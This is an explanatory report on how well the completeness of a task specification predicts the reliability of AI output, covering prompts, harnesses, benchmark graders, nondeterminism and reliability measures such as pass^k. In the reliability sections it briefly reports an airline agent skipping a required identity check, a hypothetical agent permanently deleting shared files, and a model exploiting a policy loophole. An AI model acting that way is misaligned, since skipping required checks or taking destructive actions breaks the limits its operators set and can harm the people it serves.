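# How well does the completeness of a task specification predict the reliability of AI output?

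## How an AI system is given a task and how its work is scored

A task specification is everything a user tells an AI system about a piece of work, including the goal, the context, the constraints on how to do it, and any examples. A complete specification leaves little room for an output the user would reject. Users often assume that a complete specification makes a correct result likely. This report examines the evidence on how well completeness predicts reliability, meaning how often and how consistently the output meets the user's requirements. A requirement is a condition the output must meet, whether or not anyone has written it down. Most of the evidence concerns language models and the agents built on them.

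### Language models and prompts

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are short units such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Separate software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for each token in the answer.

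The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content, from which it learns broad patterns of language and knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Both stages are finished before a user gives the model a task, so the user influences the result mainly through the text they enter.

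That text, the prompt, has to fit in the context window, which is the limited amount of text the model can process at once. In most products, the prompt consists of a system prompt followed by the user's message. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the system prompt as fixed text that precedes every call to the model and frames the task. Someone who types a question into a travel site therefore supplies only part of the specification, and usually never sees the part the site's developer wrote.

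### Agents and harnesses

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) represents a model as a function, y = LM(c), where c is the input context and y is the output. An agent is a system that makes one or more such calls while interacting with the outside world. It receives a task, records its progress, takes in what its tools return, and then continues, asks for information, runs a check or stops. By this definition, a model that answers once is the limiting case of an agent, with one call and no external action.

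When a customer writes to a shop about a refund, a model that answers once can only produce a reply. An agent might first output a short structured command to look up the order. Software runs the command and adds the order record to the context, and the next output might be a command to issue a credit. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses this case to describe a cycle in which the output becomes an action, the action produces an observation, and the observation changes the context for the next call. A mistake by the agent can therefore cost the shop money, while a mistake in a one-off reply might only cause some confusion.

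The harness is the software that runs this cycle. It controls which text reaches the model, which tools the model can call, where notes and files live, when checks run and when the work stops. For example, *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The older word "scaffold" often means the same thing, though some authors reserve it for what engineers assemble before a run, such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), that distinction does not hold up well in practice, because the harness keeps rebuilding those parts while the agent works.

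*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) treats every component of a harness, from memory to web search, as a way to put into the context everything useful for the current step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. The person writes the opening request, but files, search results and error messages are added to the context as the run goes on, and late in a long task they may make up most of it.

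### The parts of a prompt

One example of a specification is the system prompt of an AI travel adviser, which *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces from an online source. The prompt has an opening sentence and seven bullet points. In the paper's illustration, a user then asks the adviser to plan a seven-day trip to China in July.

| Part | What it covers | In the travel prompt |
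|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result that the person wants | Personalised travel recommendations, itineraries and tips |
| Context | Background that bears on the task | The role of trip adviser and the subjects it covers, such as lodging and dining; from the user's message, China, seven days, July |
| Constraints | Limits on how the system may do the work and what it may touch | No bookings or payments; a friendly, casual and culturally sensitive tone; questions to the user where preferences are unclear |
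| Examples | Sample inputs with outputs that the person would accept | None. The developer could add a request for a cheap weekend in Lisbon, followed by a good itinerary for it |

Some lines fit more than one label. For example, the instruction to consider budget and travel dates refers to context that the user has to supply, but it is also a constraint, because an itinerary that ignores the budget violates it.

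*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a requirement as a statement of a user's goals that sets out how a system should behave. One of its examples, for a travel adviser, is that the reply should start with a short summary. Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for their travel task. They took some from the existing prompt and got others by having a language model brainstorm likely failures and look for faults in the outputs of smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they thought important, and the researchers kept any that at least one person had marked. The final list includes the ban on bookings. It also includes visa rules and weather warnings, which the original prompt doesn't mention.

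### How a benchmark scores outputs

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. An evaluation harness, which is separate from the agent's own harness, runs the tasks, records the steps and adds up the scores.

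The simplest grader compares the output with a stored answer. Exact matching suits questions with one correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a particular quarter. It is fast and cheap, and it always gives the same output the same score. But it marks correct answers wrong when they are written in an unexpected form. For example, "$4.2 million" does not match "4,200,000 dollars" unless someone has written the comparison to allow for it.

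A grader can check code by running it. Benchmark designers often use tests that the agent cannot read while it works. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes reported problems from popular Python projects. A solution succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed, so two quite different pieces of code can both succeed. However, tests can enforce requirements that the task description omits. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests work only with one location, a competent agent may fail because it saved the file elsewhere.

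A program can also check a single rule. Another task in Yang and colleagues' study, writing product descriptions, requires at least 500 characters and no Markdown formatting, and a few lines of code can confirm both. For agents, the check often concerns the state of the world after the run. A booking agent is scored on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, not on its final message that it has booked the flight.

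Many requirements, such as that an itinerary be culturally sensitive, cannot be checked by a short program. For these, evaluators use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Yang and colleagues had a model draft a step-by-step plan for checking each requirement, then had a model apply the plan to each output. If a requirement is conditional, the first step in the plan is to check whether it applies. For example, a domestic trip needs no visa reminder, so its itinerary automatically counts as meeting that requirement.

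LLM judges can score large volumes of open-ended text, but their verdicts can vary between runs, and vague criteria make them inconsistent. Anthropic recommends calibrating these judges against human graders, who set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive.

Benchmarks often combine these methods. For the refund case, Anthropic describes a test in which programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and resolved the ticket within ten turns, while an LLM judge rates the empathy and clarity of the replies. The designers must decide whether an attempt has to satisfy every grader or only reach a threshold for the combined score.

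A score measures agreement with the benchmark's criteria, which can differ from what a user would want. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it used a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better solution. A score also depends on both the model and the harness, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls on evaluators to report the system version, environment, task specification and success criteria alongside the result.

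### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

Two runs can differ even when the prompt, the model and the harness stay the same. The main reason lies in the step that picks each token. Software converts the model's scores into probabilities and then, in most applications, draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

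where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy version of the refund case, in which the vocabulary has only four tokens and each stands for an action.

| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
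| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

At a temperature of 1, this agent would look up the order in about 64 out of 100 runs and escalate the case in about 20, even though the customer's message is the same each time. In a chat, a different token may change only a phrase, but in an agent it can change the action. Each output then becomes part of the context for the next step, so two runs that first differ by a single token can end very differently.

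Setting the temperature to zero normally makes the software choose the highest-scoring token every time, with no random draw. Commercial services can still give different outputs for the same prompt at this setting. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by an AI company, traces most of this variation to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. The scores for one person's prompt therefore shift very slightly with the number of other people using the service. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

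An agent's output can also vary for reasons unrelated to how the software picks tokens. A web page or database record may change between runs, or the provider may replace the model with a newer version. Because a single run produces only one of the possible outputs, evaluators usually run each task several times before they report a score.

### Two grounds for trusting an output

A person can rely on an AI output for two reasons. Input-based assurance is the inference that the output is probably right because the specification was clear and complete and the system was capable. Output checking means that someone read the output, tested it or compared it with an independent source. For the China itinerary, input-based assurance might rest on a prompt that gave the traveller's nationality, dates and budget and asked for the entry rules. Output checking would mean looking up the entry rules and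 comparing them with the itinerary.

Much of the appeal of writing a specification is that it takes less work than checking outputs. A developer can use one specification for any number of outputs, but each output needs its own check, which may require an expert.

Systems engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* defines verification as justifying that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. Assurance, the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, requires both, along with sound design and implementation. In these terms, someone who trusts an output because the specification was complete is treating a careful specification as a substitute for some of the verification.

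Developers need to know how far that substitution works because they write a prompt once and strangers then use it in situations the developers never see. A person with a one-off request has an easier task because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the prompt succeeds if it yields one satisfactory response. This advantage shrinks as people delegate larger tasks. Ma and colleagues describe prompts that have grown from simple instructions into something like detailed essays, and a person who gives such a prompt to an agent may see only the result of many unsupervised steps.

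The question also matters to people who approve high-stakes uses without writing any prompts themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, includes procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. A hospital manager, for example, must approve or reject a system for drafting discharge letters before it has written most of them. At that point the manager can examine the specification and earlier test results, and decide whether a clinician will check each letter before it goes out.

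## What it means for a specification to be complete

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI system to list the company's top customers. The manager wants the ten customers who brought in the most revenue in the last financial year, but the request doesn't specify the measure (revenue, profit or number of orders), the period or the length of the list. A list of the five customers who placed the most orders last month would fit the request, but the manager would reject it.

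### A definition in terms of sets

Let S be the specification and K the background knowledge it assumes, such as the dates of the company's financial year. Write A(S, K) for the set of outputs that fit S when someone reads it with K, and U for the set of outputs that the user would accept. The specification is complete if

A(S, K) ≠ ∅ and A(S, K) ⊆ U

A specification is complete if at least one output fits it and the user would accept every output that fits. The manager's request fails the second condition. It would meet that condition if the manager added "ten, by revenue, last financial year", or without any added words if K included a company convention that fixed all three points.

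The two sets need not be equal. If the manager doesn't mind whether the list comes as a table or as bullet points, a request can be complete whether it leaves the format open or requires a table. In *Position*, a paper on natural and formal languages, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) use the term "indifferent underspecification" for leaving open a choice the user doesn't mind about. Their version of U contains the outputs that satisfy both the constraints the user wrote down and the ones the user merely expects.

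They also measure how demanding a task is. If all outputs are equally likely, the measure is the logarithm of the ratio of possible outputs to acceptable ones. When one output in 1,024 is acceptable, S and K together must supply log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A request for any poem needs very few bits, so a few words can specify it completely.

Researchers who work with formal specifications use similar sets but disagree about the names. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models translate programming tasks into logic. One task asks for the largest position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the answer is 1, counting from 0. The model's most common wrong formula, which appeared in 8 of 30 attempts, also allowed −1. That formula is incomplete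 by the definition above. Dai and colleagues call it complete but unsound, because they use "complete" for a specification that admits every intended answer. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on training models to write specifications, uses "complete" in nearly the sense used here, but compares the specification with an existing program rather than with a user's wishes.

### Length, precision, consistency and correctness

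A short specification can be more complete than a long one. "Sort these surnames alphabetically" is four words long, and a user would reject few of the outputs that fit it. The travel adviser's system prompt in the previous section is many times longer, yet an itinerary that ignores visa rules fits it. Extra words can also repeat what is already clear. In Wagner and colleagues' example, "a cat, not a dog", the words "not a dog" may prevent a misreading but rule out nothing new.

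A specification can be precise without being complete. "List every customer with net revenue above €250,000, in descending order" gives an exact threshold but no period. *Evaluating and Improving Prompt Quality in LLM-Based Assistants*, a review of 21 studies by Reinhard, Sajzev and colleagues, distinguishes precise prompts, which have specific wording, from complete ones, which contain all the information the model needs. Few of the studies address completeness, four according to the review's text and six according to its table, compared with 18 and 17 for clarity.

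A specification is consistent if its requirements do not contradict each other. Zowghi and Gervasi (2003), in *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, describe consistency as an internal property, whereas completeness depends on something outside the specification. "List our top customers" is consistent but incomplete. A request for a summary of under 100 words, in five paragraphs of at least 40 words each, is inconsistent, so no output fits it. Without the first condition in the definition, this request would count as complete, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Zowghi and Gervasi point out that adding requirements to fill a gap can introduce a contradiction, and deleting a requirement to remove a contradiction can open a gap.

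Correctness, in their practical sense, means that the specification serves the customer's business goals. Suppose the manager wants the list in order to offer discounts to customers who are likely to leave. A list of the ten largest by revenue would be what the manager asked for and would accept, but it would be the wrong list for that purpose. A complete specification can therefore be incorrect, because completeness depends on what the user would accept, and the user may be mistaken about the goal. If the manager writes "profit" but means revenue, the request is incomplete by the definition, because the manager would reject the outputs that fit it, even though the remedy is to replace a word rather than add one.

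### Missing and ambiguous requirements

An unacceptable output can fit a specification when a requirement is missing or has several reasonable readings. In *AM-Bench*, a benchmark for agents, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced both problems into the goal, context and constraints of the same tasks.

| Part of the task | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (counting lines in a file) | Asks for a suitable summary instead of a line count | Names the file but not what to produce |
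| Context (sales report) | Refers to the available sources instead of the authoritative one | Gives no guidance on sources or on how to submit the report |
| Constraint (scheduling) | Bans clearly secret material but describes the profile tools as resources for the task | Leaves the ban on access out of the request |

In the customer request, "top" is ambiguous, while the time period and the list's length are missing. Both kinds of gap enlarge A(S, K) in the same way. A reviewer can point to "top" and ask what it means, but will notice the missing time period only if they already know that such a list needs one.

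Ambiguity can also go unnoticed, because the writer has only one reading in mind. *A Never-Ending Story* (Leite, 2025) repeats a dialogue by the requirements researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Able has written a rule in formal logic under which everyone enrolled in a course is a student. Baker doubts that only students enrol, and Able answers that this is what "student" means. The formal notation had not settled what the word meant. "Customer" is ambiguous too, since three subsidiaries of one group could count as one customer or three. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives an example from a standard coding benchmark, in which the task is to return the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The benchmark's tests accept only the largest whole number, although the largest number of any kind is an equally natural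 reading.

A specification can be incomplete even when every statement in it is correct. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) examines documents that set out how devices should handle each other's messages. A formal grammar defines which messages are valid, and ordinary prose describes what the receiver should do with them. If the prose does not determine what the receiver should do with some valid message, a reviewer who checks the document line by line may still find no error.

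### The account from requirements engineering

Software engineers were asking when a specification is complete long before language models existed. Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", is one of the most influential accounts of requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out and writing down what a system has to achieve. Zave summarizes its message about requirements as the view that the environment is "the only thing" that matters. The customer cares about what happens in the world, and the machine is a means of bringing that about.

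The paper separates three kinds of statement. A requirement (R) states what the customer wants to be true in the world. Domain knowledge (K) describes what is true of the world regardless of the machine. A specification (S) describes behaviour that engineers can implement directly, in terms of events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the paper's definitions, distinguishes them by grammatical mood. Domain knowledge is indicative, like a statement of fact, while requirements and specifications are optative, like a wish.

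Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, illustrates the relationship with a lift. The requirement is that the car rise to a floor and stop there. The controller can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so the specification (S) tells it to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on and then switch it off. Two facts about the equipment (K) connect this behaviour to the requirement. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore halts a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a different motor let it travel 12 inches, the same specification would leave the car 3.75 inches too high, so whether S is complete depends on K.

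Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson consider requirements engineering finished:

1. The customer has accepted each requirement, and has agreed that R as a whole expresses everything the customer wants from the project.
2. Someone has checked that the statements in K are true.
3. S refers only to what the machine shares with its environment, does not constrain that environment and does not refer to the future.
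4. A proof shows that R follows from K and S, written K, S ⊢ R.
5. A proof shows that K and S are consistent.

The two conditions in the set definition closely resemble the two proofs. If R follows from K and S, then every outcome that fits both satisfies R, which corresponds to A(S, K) ⊆ U. If K and S are consistent, at least one outcome fits both, so A(S, K) is not empty. Jureta explains that the consistency proof is necessary because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove every requirement from an inconsistent specification.

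A prompt usually mixes the three kinds of statement. A request for a trip to China may state a wish (seven days in July), a fact (the traveller's nationality) and a rule for the system (make no bookings). Most of K is usually unwritten, and nobody has checked whether the model's output rests on the same assumptions as the user's request. Even in Zave and Jackson's careful version, proof covers only the step from K and S to R, and the first condition depends on an informal check that the customer has left nothing out.

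### Putting numbers on the gaps

The customer request shows how gaps could affect reliability. Suppose the system guesses the measure correctly with a chance of 0.8, the period with 0.6 and the length with 0.5. These figures are invented for illustration. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. Even with every requirement stated, the system might still add up the invoices wrongly, so let e be its chance of carrying out a fully stated task. Then

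P(success) = e × ∏ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance of guessing requirement i, and the product runs over the requirements that the user has not stated.

| What the manager states | Chance that every guess is right | Chance of success if e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.24 | 0.216 |
| The measure | 0.30 | 0.270 |
| The period | 0.40 | 0.360 |
| The length | 0.48 | 0.432 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.900 |

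Stating requirement i multiplies the chance of success by 1/pᵢ. Stating the measure helps least, because the system would probably have guessed it, even though the manager may think it the most important choice. Stating the length doubles the chance. The first four requests in the table are all incomplete, but their chances of success differ by a factor of two, so reliability depends on which requirements are missing as well as how many.

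The independence assumption is doubtful because a system may get all three choices right together if it identifies the request as the company's usual annual report, or several wrong if it mistakes it for a monthly report. Depending on how the guesses are related, the probability that all three are right could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, even if the individual chances stay the same.

The figure of 0.6 for the period can also be read in two ways. The system may choose the right period in 60% of runs for this manager, or it may choose the same period every time and be right for 60% of managers. Rerunning the request can help only if the choice varies, and Richter and Papadakis found that coding models often repeat the same wrong interpretation.

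The formula treats e as fixed, although Yang and colleagues found that models follow stated requirements less reliably as a prompt states more of them. It also does not account for the system asking a question, and it treats a list with one extra name as no better than a list of the wrong customers. It assumes, too, that someone has already identified the three gaps.

### Hard cases for the definition

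Some requirements, such as the visa reminder, matter only in rare situations. Yang and colleagues also mention a ban on dangerous activities, which models seldom violate but which matters a great deal when they do. A prompt that many people will use has to meet the definition for every message they might send, so neglecting even one situation makes it incomplete. Yang and colleagues argue that developers who write a prompt, look at some outputs and patch what goes wrong will overlook such requirements. If one trip in 200 exposes a gap, a developer who tries 20 random trips has about a 90% chance (0.995²⁰) of not seeing it.

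Jackson notes that any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and Berry (1997), in *Requirements Iceberg*, compares writing a specification to drafting a contract that covers situations nobody has anticipated. Zowghi and Gervasi conclude that absolute completeness is impossible to define and measure, since "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself". They fall back on sufficient completeness, which depends on the type of system. For a safety-critical system, it could mean covering the design constraints and the requirements that engineers derived from a hazard analysis. This is a reason to treat completeness as a matter of degree and to give more weight to the gaps that could do the most harm.

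People may also discover what they want only when they see a result. The manager reads the list, notices that the largest customer is a reseller, and decides that resellers should not be on it. Wagner and colleagues call these latent preferences. The request may have been complete if U means what the manager would have accepted when writing it, but it was incomplete if U means what the manager accepts on reading the list, though nobody could have known that at the time. The later judgement is more useful for reliability because it determines whether the manager can use the list, but relying on it means that U can change after the specification is written. Leite argues more broadly that using software changes what people need from it, and counts the belief that good engineering alone produces complete requirements among the field's lasting misunderstandings.

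A more basic problem, according to Yang and colleagues, is that a task has no fixed set of requirements, because developers and settings have different priorities. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that customised requirements are hard to predict and have to come from the person. This is a serious objection to any score such as "18 of 20 requirements stated", which depends on who drew up the list and would change if someone split one requirement into three. The set definition avoids counting requirements because it refers to the outputs that a particular user would accept. However, it is harder to apply to groups. If one manager accepts only five names and another only a full ranking, no single list satisfies both, and a specification can be complete for both only if it makes the output depend on who is asking.

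### Whether completeness can be known in advance

To confirm that a specification is complete, someone has to compare A(S, K) with U. Dai and colleagues point out that no program can make this comparison, because only the user knows the intended set. Even users do not have that set written down, and they often recognise an unacceptable output only when they see it. In *Are my requirements complete?*, Meyer (2019) tells practitioners that "to a certain extent" they cannot be sure their requirements are complete.

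Before the work starts, people can still learn a good deal about how complete a specification is. Some tasks are narrow enough to describe fully, such as the list-position task above, where one short formula covers the intended behaviour. For wider tasks, a team can check the specification against an agreed standard, such as a list of known hazards. It can also invent bad outputs and see whether the specification rules them out. For example, a manager who imagines getting a list that covers only last month will notice that the request allows it.

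Dai and colleagues automated part of this work. They had a model write each specification in two artificial languages, which they designed so that the model could not simply copy the structure of one version into the other. Their system accepted a specification only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. Among the accepted specifications that also allowed the known correct answers, the method caught 98.6% of faulty program variants on one benchmark and 96.2% on another, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative. In a case study, disagreement between the two versions exposed an ambiguity in the task description.

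These methods can find gaps, but they cannot show that none remain. The researchers could score the specifications because the benchmarks came with reference answers, but the manager has to think of the bad lists unaided and may never think of resellers. The model's two versions also start from the same description, so both may omit a requirement that the user never mentioned, and the solver will then find that they agree.

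## What reliable output means and what it would take to predict it

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) explains why this definition is hard to apply to AI agents. It requires agreement on what counts as failure, but an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route. It also requires a known range of demands, but an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance.

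They therefore measure four properties that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions, and robustness is stable performance when conditions change. Predictability means the system's confidence matches its results, and safety means its failures do limited harm. They keep the average success rate separate from these properties. A user needs to know both, because a capable system can be erratic and an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent.

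### Average success and consistency

The average success rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which estimates of this rate from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

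The average also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. In an example from Huang and colleagues, one system solves every task in one of three runs, while another solves a third of the tasks in all three runs and the rest in none. Two measures distinguish them. Pass@k is the share of tasks a system solves at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k runs.

| Measure | Solves every task once in three runs | Solves a third of tasks every time |
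|---|---|---|
| Average success | 33% | 33% |
| pass@3 | 100% | 33% |
| pass^3 | 0% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.11 | 1 |

The last row shows Rabanser and colleagues' measure, the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. It equals 1 if each task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds in exactly half its runs.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k. If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimates for that task are

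pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With six successes in eight runs, pass^3 is 20/56, or about 36%, while pass@3 is 100%, because any three runs include at least one success.

The average success rate alone does not determine pass^k. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and so has a 0.75³ ≈ 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. This assumes the agent has the same 75% chance on every task. If it always solves three-quarters of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass^3 is 75%. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early τ-bench result that falls between these patterns. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, averaged 61% on retail tasks and had a pass^8 of 25%. If it had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost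 every time.

Pass@k is useful when someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with a good set of tests can run an agent three times and keep a version that passes. A shop's refund agent normally gets one attempt per customer, and the refund takes effect at once, so pass^k is more relevant. The second system in the table would also be easier for the shop to manage, because the shop could learn which tasks the system completes reliably and send the others to staff. However, pass^k can miss partial progress. If an agent improves from one success in three attempts to two, pass^3 stays at zero, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also compares the number of successes on each task.

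Models now succeed more often on average, but their consistency has not improved as much. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two agent benchmarks. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but the study's overall reliability score improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and the researchers used only one harness for each.

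### Stability when the model or its surroundings change

A prompt that works today may stop working when the provider updates the model. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can alter reliability in ways the average success rate does not show. Suppose the old model solves the first 80 of 100 tasks and the new one solves the last 80. Both score 80%, but 20 tasks that used to work now fail.

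Developers look for such losses with regression tests, which rerun tasks the system already handles. Anthropic recommends that these tests have a pass rate of nearly 100%, so that a drop shows something has broken.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to three other changes: tool failures, altered data formats and reworded instructions. For each, they divide accuracy after the change by accuracy before it and cap the result at 1. Like the average, this ratio doesn't show whether the same tasks still succeed. In the example above it would be 80/80 = 1, even though 20 tasks that had succeeded now failed.

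### Compliance and the severity of failures

An agent can produce the requested result and still break a rule. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that must verify each caller's identity. A caller volunteers a booking reference, and the agent skips the check and changes the booking correctly. The caller is the account holder, so no harm follows, but someone who guessed a reference could have taken advantage of the skipped check. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule, whatever the outcome.

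Severity is about how bad the failures are. Two file-management agents might both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder while the other permanently deletes shared files. To compare such agents, Rabanser and colleagues give each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity. Their safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

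An agent that commits a minor violation on 20% of tasks gets a safety score of 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95. An agent that commits a severe violation on 5% of tasks gets the same score (1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95), although few organisations would treat the two as interchangeable. The researchers leave safety out of their overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, so readers also need to see the frequency and severity of violations separately.

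### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that completeness predicts reliability can mean three things:

1. Completing a specification raises the chance of success on the same task, which is a causal effect.
2. Tasks with fuller specifications succeed more often, which is a correlation.
3. Knowing that a specification is complete helps someone pick out the outputs that are right.

Statisticians treat prediction and causal inference as separate problems. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) distinguishes describing data, predicting an outcome, and predicting what would have happened under different conditions. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, add that accurate predictions do not establish a causal effect, and that a causal effect can exist without allowing useful predictions about individual cases.

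An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. A team has 200 similar tasks and gives a random 100 of them a complete specification and the other 100 an incomplete one. The team runs each task once and scores every output against the full set of requirements.

| Specification | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Incomplete | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| All | 120 | 80 | 60% |

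### The causal effect

The effect of a complete specification is the success rate if every task had one minus the rate if none did. Because the team chose at random which tasks got a complete specification, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and the estimated effect is 75 − 45 = 30 percentage points. Running each task with both versions of its specification, on the same model and harness, would measure the effect more precisely.

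An average effect can combine gains and losses. The figures would fit a case in which completing the specification fixes 30 outputs in 100 and breaks none, or one in which it fixes 55 and breaks 25, perhaps because the added text distracts the model. In either case, a developer who can fill the gaps with little effort has a good reason to do so.

### Correlation and confounding

Correlation measures how closely two things vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a table with two rows and two columns, it is

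(75 × 55 − 25 × 45) / √(100 × 100 × 120 × 80) ≈ 0.31

Completeness accounts for about 0.09 of the variation in success, which is the square of this correlation. The correlation also depends on how common complete specifications are. If only one in 20 were complete, with the same success rates of 75% and 45%, the correlation would fall to about 0.13, although the effect would still be 30 percentage points.

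Outside an experiment, complete specifications can correlate with success without causing it. Suppose easy tasks succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 30%, however complete the specification is. Easy tasks are also easier to specify, so they make up three-quarters of the complete specifications and a quarter of the incomplete ones. The complete ones then succeed 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of the time, and the incomplete ones 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30% = 45%. These are the same rates as in the experiment, but here adding the missing details would not improve them. The writer's skill can also produce such a correlation, because a person who writes thorough specifications may also choose more suitable tasks or supply better files.

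Confounding can also hide a real effect. If people write complete specifications only for hard tasks, a 30-point improvement in reliability might only bring those tasks level with the easy ones.

In *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) reports similar numbers from a real case. The study covers 3,180 sets of code changes that GitHub's Copilot agent proposed in response to issues, which are written descriptions of bugs or requested features. A language model scored the issues on 32 criteria. Developers accepted 77% of the changes when the issue scored well on every criterion associated with acceptance, and 46% when it scored poorly on all of those criteria.

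That 31-point gap does not measure how much better writing would raise acceptance. Some of the criteria, such as whether the job is small or of a familiar type, describe the task more than the text. Sayagh also selected the criteria because they correlated with higher acceptance in the same data, which tends to widen the gap. Issues with good steps for reproducing a bug had an acceptance rate about 12 points lower than issues without them. The steps themselves are unlikely to do harm, so a plausible explanation is that people write them for difficult bugs. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of success, since developers may reject correct code for a feature that is not a priority.

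### Picking out the right output

A confounded correlation can still help someone sort outputs, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same. How well it does so depends on discrimination and calibration.

Discrimination is a predictor's ability to score correct outputs above incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

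The experiment gives 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs of one success and one failure. In 43% of the pairs only the success had a complete specification, in 12% only the failure did, and in 45% both or neither did. The AUC counts ties as half, so it is 0.43 + 0.45/2, or about 0.66. Sayagh's best model reached 0.72, though it also used features of the project.

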